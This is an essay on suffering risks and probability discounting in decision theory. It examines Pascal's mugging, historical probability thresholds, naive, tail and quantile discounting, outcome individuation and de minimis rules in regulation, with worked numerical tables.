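With no record of past cases, we can look for smaller examples of how an s-risk might arise. One suggested route is a "near miss", in which developers try to make an AI system care about suffering but accidentally give it the wrong goal. DiGiovanni describes a minor precedent at OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people disliked. Because of a bug, it learned to produce as many of them as possible. This shows that a system can end up with the opposite of its intended goal, but not how often that would happen in a powerful system or whether it would cause suffering.

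Forecasters can combine such evidence into a number, but it is hard to tell whether they have done it well. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Superforecasters have strong records mainly on short-range questions, and there is little evidence about whether that skill carries over to events decades away. Estimates also depend on who is asked. The median answer among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of between 40 and 60 per cent on a very similar question among the audience at a Harvard event. Estimates of s-risks, which are harder to define, would probably agree no better.

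Some possibilities, such as the mugger's magic powers, have no record or precedent. We assign those powers a positive probability only because we are reluctant to call anything impossible. Baumann can seem to rely on the same reluctance when he argues in his FAQ that dismissing s-risks would require high confidence that is hard to justify.

But this argument is much stronger for a broad category than for a detailed story. If we are 99.9999 per cent sure that the future won't contain vastly more suffering than the past, we should expect to be wrong only once in a million equally confident claims about the distant future. Nobody has a record close to that. A detailed story needs more support, because if a million incompatible stories are equally plausible, each can have a probability of at most one in a million. So humility is a reason to take s-risks as a whole seriously, but very little reason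 to believe the mugger.

A probability estimate that depends mostly on uncertainty about which theory is right can also change quickly. Suppose you are 10 per cent confident in a theory on which astronomical suffering has a 1 in 100 chance, and 90 per cent confident in one on which the chance is 1 in a million. Your overall estimate is then about 1 in 1,000. It would fall to 1 in a million if research refuted the pessimistic theory, and rise to 1 in 100 if research confirmed it. Finding out which theory is right may therefore be more useful than acting on the combined estimate. 80,000 Hours reports that current work on s-risks tends to focus on research, and on persuading more people to do it, because so much remains uncertain.

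## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Estimates of s-risks are rough, but they may not need to be precise if very small probabilities don't matter. Probability discounting is the view that we should treat every probability below some threshold as zero when deciding what to do. Someone who accepts it doesn't have to settle whether the mugger's chance of telling the truth is 1 in 10^20 or 1 in 10^30, since both are far below the threshold.

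### Bernoulli's answer to an infinite gamble

The view began as a solution to the St Petersburg gamble. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013) translates a letter of 9 September 1713 in which the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli describes an early version. A player throws a die until a six comes up. If the prize is one coin for a six on the first throw, two on the second, three on the third and so on, the player wins six coins on average. If the prize doubles with each throw instead, the average prize is infinite.

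Bernoulli thought that "the cases which have a very small probability must be neglected" (in a translation that Kosonen quotes), but he saw that someone still had to work out how small a probability had to be before it could be ignored. In *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, Neugebauer (2010) varied the length of the gamble in an experiment and found support for Bernoulli's conjecture that people do neglect such cases, though this doesn't show that they are right to do so.

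Two philosophers have recently defended the practice, for different reasons. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we are required to ignore very small probabilities. His reason is that people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging will very probably, and needlessly, end up "poor and on death's door".

Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 only that we are permitted to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. One of his reasons concerns the Pasadena game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n dollars when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. The possible results contribute 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order, these terms sum to about 0.69, but other orders can give any number. If the player ignores every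 result whose probability is below some threshold, only finitely many terms remain, and their sum is the same in any order.

This argument does little to help someone who wants to ignore a tiny chance of hell. As Kosonen notes, Smith allows that the threshold might not apply to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and a choice between a guaranteed harm and a tiny chance of a single hell involves only such prospects. Monton's argument does apply to this choice. But if Smith is right that discounting is optional, a person who gives up a lot to avoid that hell isn't being irrational.

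### Three thresholds

The French naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. He thought reasonable people ignore that chance. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same century, chose 1 in 144,768. Monton chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion (5 × 10^-16), roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails fifty times in a row.

All three thresholds give the St Petersburg gamble a finite expected value. The usual version pays 2^n dollars if the first head comes on toss n, so each possible n adds one dollar to the expected prize. Buffon's threshold excludes every n above 13, which makes the gamble worth about $13. It is worth about $17 at Condorcet's threshold and $50 at Monton's.

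Condorcet's number is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. He thought this difference would worry nobody, and he used this small change in a probability to decide which probabilities are small.

The man in Buffon's example faces the same risk every day, and a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of death adds up to about 3.6 per cent over a year. Most people would not ignore a risk that large, which makes Buffon's figure less reassuring.

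Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason. On his view, a threshold of one half would be irrational, but no single number is correct for everyone. Kosonen finds this acceptable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where we want to know which prospects are actually better. With subjective thresholds, two people could agree on an s-risk's probability and severity but disagree about whether to ignore it.

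### How the rule works

Kosonen calls the simplest version naive discounting. It has three steps:

1. For each option, set aside every outcome with a probability below the threshold.
2. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Choose the option with the highest expected value.

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. One option has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 1,000 years of suffering and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing 10^12 years, and otherwise causes none. The other causes 200 years for certain. The first option's expected suffering is 10,000,100 years, so an ordinary maximiser chooses the second. A discounter ignores the 10^12-year outcome and rescales the remaining probabilities, which reduces the first option's expected suffering to 0.1/0.99999 × 1,000, or just over 100 years, and so chooses the first.

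The rule changes decisions but not beliefs. Kosonen points out that someone who gave the mugger's story a probability of zero could never come to believe it by the standard rule for updating on evidence, even after visiting the Seventh Dimension. A discounter still gives the story a small probability, so evidence can raise it, and the discounter would start to take the mugger seriously once it rose above the threshold.

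Here is how the three thresholds treat four suffering risks:

| Chance of the suffering | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Count | Count | Count |
| 1 in 1,000 | Count | Count | Count |
| 1 in a million | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 10^20 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

A discounter can therefore explain why a 1-in-1,000 risk should come before a 1-in-10^20 risk, even if the second has equal or greater expected suffering. Under the older thresholds, a discounter would also ignore s-risks altogether if their probability were only 1 in a million, a figure compatible with some of the specialists' vaguer statements.

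Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold still gives full weight to risks above it, so they can make choices that look fanatical. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold rules out every objectionable choice without also ruling out acceptable ones. Lowering the threshold means counting more remote risks of extreme suffering, while raising it means ignoring risks that justify ordinary precautions.

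### One person's share

So far the table has covered the chance that the suffering happens. A person deciding whether to help prevent it may care more about the chance that their help makes a difference, which can be far smaller. Kosonen calls this the no difference argument. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she describes it as the strongest of three arguments that discounting undermines longtermism, the view that the far future matters most in our most important decisions.

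Kosonen's example is a donor named Shivani, who has $10,000. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, she can expect to save about two lives. If she gives it to AI safety, she lowers the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe within a century by 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen assumes that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 and that $1 billion would cut it by one hundredth. Shivani's donation is 1/100,000 of that sum, so it removes one ten-millionth of the risk.

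Suppose a donation removes the same fraction of each suffering risk in the table:

| Chance of the suffering | Chance that the donation prevents it | Buffon and Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a billion | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 billion | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 trillion | Ignore | Count |
| 1 in 10^20 | 1 in 10^27 | Ignore | Ignore |

Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds now reverse the verdict on the first two risks, and Monton's can too when the contribution is smaller. For example, Kosonen estimates that spending $10,000 on looking for asteroids lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 33,000 trillion, which is below even Monton's threshold.

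But naive discounting doesn't lead to the second table, because it applies the threshold to the probability of each outcome. A hell with a 1 in 1,000 chance stays well above the threshold whether or not Shivani donates. If it would contain 10^20 years of suffering, lowering its chance by 1 in 10 billion still prevents 10 billion years in expectation. To get the second table, she has to ignore improbable states of the world instead. She distinguishes a state in which the catastrophe happens whatever she does, one in which it never happens, and one in which her donation determines whether it happens, and she ignores the third because its probability is below the threshold.

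Kosonen objects that this division is arbitrary. Catastrophes can happen in many ways and vary in severity, so a finer division could make every state improbable enough to ignore. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities makes it much harder to decide rationally.

Ignoring states can also produce preferences that run in a circle. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, the threshold is 2 per cent, and Shivani has three options:

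- Bednets save two lives and leave the risk at 5 per cent.
- A pure safety project lowers the risk to 3 per cent.
- A mixed project lowers it to 4 per cent and saves one life.

She ranks the pure project above bednets because its two-point advantage is just large enough to count. She ranks bednets above the mixed project because she ignores a one-point difference and two lives are better than one. But she ranks the mixed project above the pure one, because it saves a life and the difference in risk is again only one point. According to *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, any procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore will either lead to cycles like this or still give fanatical verdicts.

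### Judging acts together

Kosonen's main reply doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In her example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, and firing any one requires a small sacrifice. Each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would very probably stop the asteroid. If every operator ignores the tiny chance that their own system will make the difference, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

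To avoid this, each operator must consider what the whole group can achieve. Kosonen suggests that the operators could do this either by lowering their thresholds until such disasters no longer occur or by evaluating everyone's choices as if one person faced them all in turn. Either way, she argues, Shivani should also count her donation, because she and other donors together have a real chance of preventing a catastrophe.

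Whether that chance is large enough still depends on the threshold. On Kosonen's figures, which she considers conservative, spending $1 billion would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. Donors would need to spend about $10 billion to reach Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, if each extra billion lowered the chance as much as the first.

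Judging acts together doesn't mean that people should pay the mugger. If a vast number of people each pay him, the chance that any of them gets the reward is no higher than if only one did, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. A group also can't remove more risk than there is, so the approach counts small contributions to preventing fairly likely disasters but still ignores the remotest ones.

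It is less clear why an individual should care what the group can do. The other operators will fire or not whatever I decide, so if I care only about results, I may wonder why their chances should affect my choice. Kosonen considers several answers. Groups may have reasons to act, and their members may have reasons to do their part. I may also help to cause a result without my contribution being decisive. In evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what we should expect if we perform them, my decision to fire matters because it is evidence that people like me will fire too. This answer works only if the other operators are similar enough to me.

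Deciding who belongs to the group is a further problem. Suppose asteroids threaten many planets, and each planet has one defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own system, none of them will fire, although some planets would probably have survived if all had tried. If they consider all the systems together, whether we should defend the Earth depends on whether distant aliens face the same choice.

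Kosonen concludes that the no difference argument fails either way. If we should judge acts together, Shivani's donation counts. If we shouldn't, discounting leads us to let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject discounting. The second half counts against discounting but doesn't show that Shivani should donate to AI safety. She might have other reasons to prefer bednets, such as doubts about whether the donation would help at all.

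### A slim chance of rescue

Naive discounting has a strange consequence even for one person acting alone. Suppose a prisoner who faces a century of torture can press a button that has a 1 in a million chance of freeing her and no downside. If she discounts naively using Buffon's threshold, she should be indifferent between pressing it and doing nothing.

This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out at least as well in every possible state and better in some. Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) gives a more everyday example. A committee must choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will visit is below the threshold, the committee ignores it and has no reason to choose the safer paint.

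The obvious fix is to use the ignored possibilities to break ties, but this works only when the options are otherwise exactly equal. Under this rule, the prisoner presses the button and the committee picks the safer paint. But if pressing the button caused the prisoner a second's discomfort, she would refuse again.

An example of Kosonen's shows that tie-breaking doesn't even prevent violations of dominance. Two space programmes could extend humanity's future, shown here in billions of years:

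| | 3% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2 and sometimes better, but a discounter whose threshold is just above 2 per cent prefers Programme 2. Under Programme 1, the chance of 5 billion years is 2 per cent, so the discounter ignores both of those columns and gets an average of 1.03 billion years. Under Programme 2, the discounter ignores only the 1 per cent chance of 5 billion years and gets 1.04 billion, so there is no tie to break. The extra 3 billion years make Programme 1 look worse because they turn a modest gain that the discounter would include into part of an outcome improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen uses the example against ignoring improbable states, but it applies equally to ignoring improbable outcomes. Tail discounting, which ignores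 the extremes of a prospect instead, avoids this problem.

### Just above and just below

A sharp threshold also makes tiny differences in probability enormously important. Suppose a hell would contain 10^20 years of suffering and the threshold is 1 in 10,000. The hell counts for about 10^16 expected years of suffering if its probability is 1 in 9,999, but for nothing if its probability is 1 in 10,001.

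Lowering the probability from the first figure to the second therefore counts as preventing 10^16 years of suffering, about 5,000 times the true expected reduction. Removing the rest of the risk then counts for nothing, although it prevents nearly 10^16 years in expectation.

The philosopher Martin Peterson, whom Lundgren and Stefánsson discuss, replies that the threshold is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, but we can still recognise clear cases. Likewise, a probability of 1 in 100 could clearly be large enough to count and 1 in 10^20 clearly too small, with no definite answer for some probabilities in between. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but it gives no guidance on these borderline cases. A 1-in-a-million s-risk could easily be one of them, since its probability is below Condorcet's threshold and far above Monton's.

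Lundgren and Stefánsson add that even a vague threshold has to depend on the number of people at risk. In a community of 100 people, a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death for each person might seem negligible, since the expected number of deaths is 0.01. Peterson thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of 1 in 10^12 is negligible, but in a population of 10^20, the expected number of deaths would be 100 million. This matters for s-risks, which may involve populations far larger than today's.

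### How ignored risks add up

Suppose a chemical gives each of 10 million people a 1 in a million chance of dying, and these people live in 200,000 villages of 50. Each village faces about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a death, which is below Buffon's threshold, so every village council ignores it. About ten people can be expected to die, and at least one almost certainly will.

Lundgren and Stefánsson use this kind of case to pose a dilemma. If each community applies the threshold to its own risk, the communities together can ignore a death that is certain to happen. A regulator who applies it to everyone must add up the risks to all present and future people, including those from chemicals that nobody has introduced yet. No real regulator could do that, and a rule that requires it doesn't save any effort.

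The same thing can happen when people judge a risk from their own point of view. In Kosonen's example, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone briefly enjoys the excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is small enough to ignore. So each person should welcome the shot, even though the falling bullet will very probably hit someone.

Risks also accumulate over time. A 1 in a million chance each year that someone brings about astronomical suffering is below both of the older thresholds, but over 10,000 years the cumulative chance is about 1 per cent. Whether a discounter ignores the danger therefore depends on the period they consider.

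The usual reply is to judge policies instead of single acts. Monton and Nicholas Smith both think a person should evaluate similar choices together, and should not ignore a risk whose combined probability is above the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seat belts. The chance of dying on one long drive may be tiny, but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to wear a belt as a habit. The post concludes that the seat belt example doesn't justify large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

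That is a reasonable answer to people who cite seat belts in defence of acting on remote possibilities. But it requires the person to stick to the policy even when each new choice, taken alone, looks pointless, and it requires the risks to be fairly independent. For example, if the only doubt is whether some kind of computer program can suffer, running it a million times doesn't make suffering more probable, though it could multiply the amount of suffering by a million.

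### De minimis rules in regulation

Risk managers have their own form of discounting, the de minimis principle, which separates risks that need attention from those too small to bother with. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles (Martin Smith, 2022). Proposed cut-offs have ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million and lower.

Some versions set the threshold by probability alone, others by probability multiplied by severity. The difference is crucial for s-risks. A 1 in 10^20 chance of 10^37 years of suffering is far below any plausible probability threshold, but its expected suffering is 10^17 years. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore needs a threshold based on probability alone.

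Regulators have also considered ignoring risks that are no greater than natural ones, or whose effects nobody could detect. Peterson rejects both ideas. Radon, a radioactive gas, occurs naturally and is still dangerous. He answers the second idea with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, the first from almost 0 to 0.5 per cent, the second from 1 to 1.5, and the third from 10 to 10.5. Investigators could identify the victims of the first substance but couldn't distinguish the third's effect from chance, even though all three are equally harmful. Effects are often undetectable when an action slightly changes the probability of something already fairly likely, as work on a 1-in-100 s-risk would.

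Some risk analysts still consider the principle useful. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to two of them, Aven and Seif, who call the principle a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". A cut-off can save time when an agency has thousands of minor hazards to check and the worst of them could kill only a few people. But with an s-risk, so much is at stake that a little more time spent on the estimate is negligible by comparison.

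Martin Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would call for a special explanation, rather than improbable ones. This avoids one way in which small risks add up. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 15,000 and a house has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos, but never both. A probability threshold lets the owner ignore each type separately but not the combined 1 in 10,000 risk of having one or the other. Abnormality doesn't add up in this way, because finding one type or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

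Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that the most abnormal outcomes are sometimes the worst. An extreme level of radon is both more abnormal and more dangerous than a moderate one, so Smith's rule could require a homeowner to worry about the moderate level and ignore the extreme one. Astronomical suffering would be unprecedented and would surely need a special explanation, so the rule might allow someone to ignore it even at a probability of 1 in 100.

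## One danger or many: how outcomes are counted

Before people can ignore improbable outcomes, they have to decide what counts as one outcome. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a future with 10^20 years of suffering. This probability is ten times Buffon's threshold and about 145 times Condorcet's, so a naive discounter who uses either threshold takes the danger seriously. An analyst then describes the same danger in more detail, as 200 scenarios that differ in who causes the suffering, where it happens and what kinds of beings suffer. At most one can come true, and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance.

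Every scenario is now below both thresholds. The discounter ignores all 200, and the expected suffering falls from 10^17 years to zero, although the analyst has found nothing that makes the future safer.

Kosonen calls this the outcome individuation problem. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve it, because the analyst can always add more detail. To get each scenario below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the analyst would have to divide the risk into more than two trillion scenarios. That takes only 41 yes-or-no details if each is equally likely to go either way, because 2^41 is about 2.2 trillion.

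Good outcomes can be split up just as easily. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone with an even chance of ten more happy years, which could go in countless slightly different ways. If each way counts as a separate outcome, each is so improbable that the discounter ignores it, and so has no reason to want the ten years.

### Cause, date and amount

If we count outcomes by cause, so that extinction from an asteroid is one outcome and extinction from a pandemic is another, the result depends on how finely we divide the causes. For suffering, we could use Baumann's three types (agential, incidental and natural). If they are equally likely, each has a chance of 1 in 3,000, which is above Buffon's threshold. But if we distinguish twenty equally likely causes, each has a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is below it. It is hard to see why cruelty under two different dictators should count as one cause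 rather than two, or why the answer should affect how much the danger matters.

Counting by cause also weakens the argument that s-risks are fairly likely because they could come about by many routes. If each route's probability is below the threshold, a discounter who treats each one as a separate outcome ignores them all, however many there are.

Dates are no better. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 risk covers the next century and is the same in every year:

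| Length of each period | Chance in each period | Buffon | Condorcet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 in 1,000 | Count | Count |
| Decade | 1 in 10,000 | Count | Count |
| Year | 1 in 100,000 | Ignore | Count |
| Month | 1 in 1.2 million | Ignore | Ignore |

Kosonen makes the same point about extinction, which could happen between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055, or an hour later. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. If every hour is equally dangerous, the chance in any one hour is about 1 in 5 million. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she says it would be "mad" to ignore such a high overall risk by dividing it this finely, but finds it hard to see how naive discounting can avoid this.

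The least arbitrary method she considers is individuation by preference, which treats two outcomes as different only if you prefer one to the other. If you care only about the amount of suffering, two futures with exactly 10^20 years of it are the same outcome, whoever causes it. This method would count the analyst's 200 scenarios as one outcome if they all contained the same amount of suffering.

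In practice, a single extra day of suffering would make one scenario worse than another and therefore a different outcome. Kosonen finds the same difficulty with extinction, because extinction on 15 February differs slightly in value from extinction on 16 February. Someone who counts outcomes this way could ignore extinction even if it were nearly certain, as long as its date was uncertain enough.

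If the possibilities are continuous, a discounter can't solve this problem by lowering the threshold until at least some outcomes are above it. Kosonen imagines throwing an ideally sharp dart at a board where every point has a different value. The chance of hitting any particular point is zero, so no threshold above zero is low enough.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes to fix this by adding the probabilities of outcomes with similar values before applying the threshold. For example, we might pool all outcomes within a factor of ten of each other. If the 200 scenarios all contain between 10^20 and 10^21 years of suffering, their combined chance is 1 in 1,000 again and the discounter takes them seriously.

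This fails, by the post's own account, for a prospect with two million equally likely outcomes, each a hundred times as large as the last. With a threshold of one in a million, the discounter would ignore every one of them. A much less exotic case is also a problem. Suppose the 200 scenarios range from 10^20 to 10^40 years, with ten in each factor of ten. Each group of ten then has a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. The discounter would count the danger if every scenario were at the mild end, but ignores it because some may be far worse.

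Tarsney mentions another possible repair, which is to ignore the least probable outcomes only until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the discounter would ignore only 20 of the 200 scenarios. But the result still depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a hell has a chance of 1 in 10,000 and everything else divides into about a million ordinary outcomes, each with a chance of about one in a million. If we count the hell as one outcome, the discounter discards about a hundred ordinary outcomes and keeps the hell. If we divide it into 200 versions, each has a chance of 1 in 2 million, and the discounter discards the hell instead.

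### Improbable states

The same problem arises if we ignore improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes, because the analyst's 200 scenarios are also 200 states. We could group together states that lead to the same results, but the grouping would then depend on which options we compare.

In one of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and the threshold is 2 per cent. Option A pays $1,000 on a 1 or a 2, and option B always pays $10. The discounter chooses A, because its 2 per cent chance of winning is just large enough to count. Option C is then added, which pays $1,000 on a 1 and $1 on any other number. Because 1 and 2 no longer have the same results, they become separate states with a 1 per cent chance each, and the discounter ignores both. The discounter now chooses B, so adding an option it doesn't want has changed its choice between the other two.

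If the discounter instead compares the options in pairs, their preferences form a cycle, as Shivani's did. Comparing each option with doing nothing avoids the cycle, but the discounter may then prefer an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, as with the two space programmes.

### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a more defensible rule, tail discounting, although they don't endorse it. A tail discounter ignores the extremes of a prospect, rather than everything that is improbable. In Kosonen's version, the rule has four steps:

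1. Rank the possible outcomes of each prospect from worst to best.
2. Remove outcomes from the worst end until their total probability equals the threshold, then do the same at the best end. If an outcome straddles a cut, remove only the part of its probability that lies beyond it.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1.
4. Choose the prospect with the highest expected value. If there is a tie, compare the expected values with nothing removed.

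This solves the individuation problem, because dividing an outcome doesn't move it in the ranking. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the analyst describes the 1-in-1,000 risk as one outcome, discounting removes a tenth of its probability and leaves 9 in 10,000. If the analyst describes it as 200 equally likely scenarios, discounting removes the worst 20, and the other 180 also have a combined chance of 9 in 10,000. Dividing each scenario further by date or cause makes no difference. The rule also works for the dart, since we can remove the worst and best parts of the board without asking how likely any single point is.

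It also gives a better answer about the space programmes. Once we remove the extremes using a threshold of 2.5 per cent, humanity survives for an average of 1.03 billion years under both programmes, and the tie-break then favours the better one.

### Extinction and the worst futures

Kosonen argues that a tail discounter will usually take near-term extinction seriously, even if it is very unlikely. Some possible futures are better than extinction, and others are worse because they contain so much suffering. If both kinds are likely enough, extinction falls between the two tails, so the discounter does not ignore it.

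Kosonen doesn't discuss what this means for s-risks, but it puts the worst of them at a disadvantage. Suppose extinction and an extreme hell each have a chance of one in a million, and the threshold is 1 in 10,000:

| Future, from worst to best | Chance | Chance after removing the tails |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme hell | 1 in a million | 0 |
| Milder futures worse than extinction | 10% | 9.99% |
| Extinction | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
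| Futures better than extinction | 90% | 90% |

The two dangers are equally unlikely, but the discounter removes only the hell. Preventing the hell still has a little value, because some of the milder bad futures then take its place in the removed part. But it counts for no more than preventing one of those milder futures with the same probability. Whether the hell would contain 10^20 or 10^50 years of suffering makes no difference, except to break a tie.

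The discounter still counts extinction only if worse futures are likely enough. If their total chance were 1 in 20,000 instead of 10 per cent, extinction would fall within the worst 1 in 10,000 and the discounter would remove it too. The result also depends on how one ranks outcomes. Someone who counts only suffering would rank an early end to all life among the very best outcomes, and would remove a one-in-a-million chance of it as part of the best extreme.

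If the worst outcome is more likely, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, it keeps nine-tenths of its probability after discounting. Lowering its chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 therefore counts in full, but eliminating the remaining chance counts for nothing if no other outcome involves suffering.

How much a tail discounter loses overall depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose we rank futures only by how much suffering they contain. For two of the distributions that produce tail dominance, the rule removes the following shares of expected suffering:

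| Threshold | Log-normal, σ = 3 | Pareto, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 24% | 43% |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 9% | 34% |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | less than 0.0001% | 4% |

With Buffon's threshold, there is still reason to focus on bad futures in the log-normal case, because what is left of the worst 1 per cent holds two-thirds of the remaining expected suffering. In the Pareto case it holds 40 per cent. Whether tail discounting removes the reason to concentrate on worst cases therefore depends on details of the distribution that nobody knows.

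Kosonen also points out that a tail discounter may have to pay Pascal's mugger. If there is already a reasonable chance of something as good as the mugger's reward, the reward isn't in the tail. The same is true of threats. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 100 chance of a future with 10^20 years of suffering, and a stranger threatens you with the same amount. If you give the threat a probability of 10^-16, it adds 10,000 years of expected suffering, and removing the tails doesn't reduce this. The stranger gains nothing by threatening more suffering, but 10,000 years may be enough to make you pay.

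Some people will think that a rule for ignoring small probabilities should also ignore a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Kosonen describes a version that does this by ranking the differences an action might make, compared with doing nothing, and removing the largest gains and losses. A small donor who has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing either extinction or a hell would then ignore both. This treats the two dangers alike, but it also lets every operator in the asteroid example ignore their own small chance of stopping a collision.

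### On either side of the cut

Beckstead and Thomas object that tail discounting is infinitely sensitive to differences in probability near the threshold, which they call "threshold timidity". In their example, if the chance of creating 10^80 lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance of creating one life that is a trillionth of a per cent above the threshold.

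They find the negative version even harder to accept. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and you must choose between two risks:

- a 1 in 9,999 chance of one year of suffering
- a 1 in 10,001 chance of 10^80 years of suffering

Removing the tails leaves about a third of a second of expected suffering from the single year and none from the 10^80 years. A tail discounter therefore chooses the risk of 10^80 years, even though its expected suffering without discounting is about 10^76 years. In cases like this, the discounter is extremely risk-seeking about bad outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas don't consider this view tenable.

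Tail discounting does avoid the sudden jump in naive discounting, because it counts only the part of a hell's probability that is above the threshold. At a chance of 1 in 9,999, a hell of 10^20 years counts for about 10^12 expected years of suffering, rather than the 10^16 it would count for under naive discounting.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a similar gradual approach, in which a probability counts for less and less as it falls towards the threshold. The post accepts that any chance above the threshold will still outweigh any chance below it, and calls this "more of a feature than a bug" for people who think very improbable prizes are worthless. This is harder to accept for harms, because it means accepting a remote chance of hell to avoid a slightly likelier headache. That is an enormous risk, whereas turning down a remote chance of paradise for a slightly likelier small benefit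 may only be cautious.

### Fanatical verdicts or circular preferences

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, the philosopher Pietro Cibinel presents these difficulties as part of a dilemma in which discounters must accept either fanatical verdicts or circular preferences. Discounters can't simply ignore every improbable outcome, because in some lotteries every outcome is improbable but none seems negligible. Letting the probability threshold vary with the context leads to the same dilemma.

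Tail discounting avoids circular preferences but not fanatical verdicts. In Tarsney's example, the chance of a catastrophe drops from 50 per cent to very slightly less. A catastrophe that likely is not in the tail, so a tail discounter gives the change exactly as much weight as someone who ignores nothing.

The same applies to a 1-in-1,000 chance of hell, so lowering it by one in a trillion counts in full. But if a hell starts with only a one-in-a-trillion chance, and nothing else bad can happen, removing that chance counts for nothing. Tail discounting therefore supports tiny contributions to preventing a fairly likely s-risk but opposes work on a remote one. Critics who think sacrifices for either are fanatical will want a stricter rule.

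### Quantile discounting

Tarsney describes such a rule, called quantile discounting, without endorsing it. To compare two options, we line up the possible outcomes of each from worst to best, then compare the worst 1 per cent of one with the worst 1 per cent of the other, the median with the median, and so on. If one option is better over a sufficiently large part of this range and the other is better over only a very small part, we choose the first, no matter how large the differences are in either part.

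Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and one second of certain discomfort would lower the chance of a 10^20-year hell from 10 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. Accepting the discomfort makes the result better over only 1 in 10,000 of the range and one second worse everywhere else. A quantile discounter therefore refuses, even though accepting would prevent 10^16 years of suffering in expectation.

The rule blocks small contributions to preventing a danger, whether the danger is likely or remote. It is therefore fully anti-fanatical in Tarsney's general sense, and by Tarsney's theorem it must sometimes produce circular preferences. This is a drawback, although the circles that follow from the rule alone are very long when the threshold is low.

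The circles can be much shorter if the agent also needs a way to decide cases that the rule leaves open. Suppose the agent compares expected suffering in those cases and has three options:

| Option | Chance of hell | Certain discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 in 10,000 | None |
| Y | 9 in 10,000 | 1 second |
| Z | 8 in 10,000 | 2 seconds |

The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, because each extra second of discomfort improves the outcome across only 1 in 10,000 of the range. But Z is better than X across 2 in 10,000 of the range, which is above the threshold, so the agent compares expected suffering. It then prefers Z to X, since two seconds of discomfort prevent 2 × 10^16 years of suffering in expectation. Lowering the threshold doesn't remove this cycle of preferences, because we can make the steps between the three options smaller to match.

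## Limits on how much suffering can count

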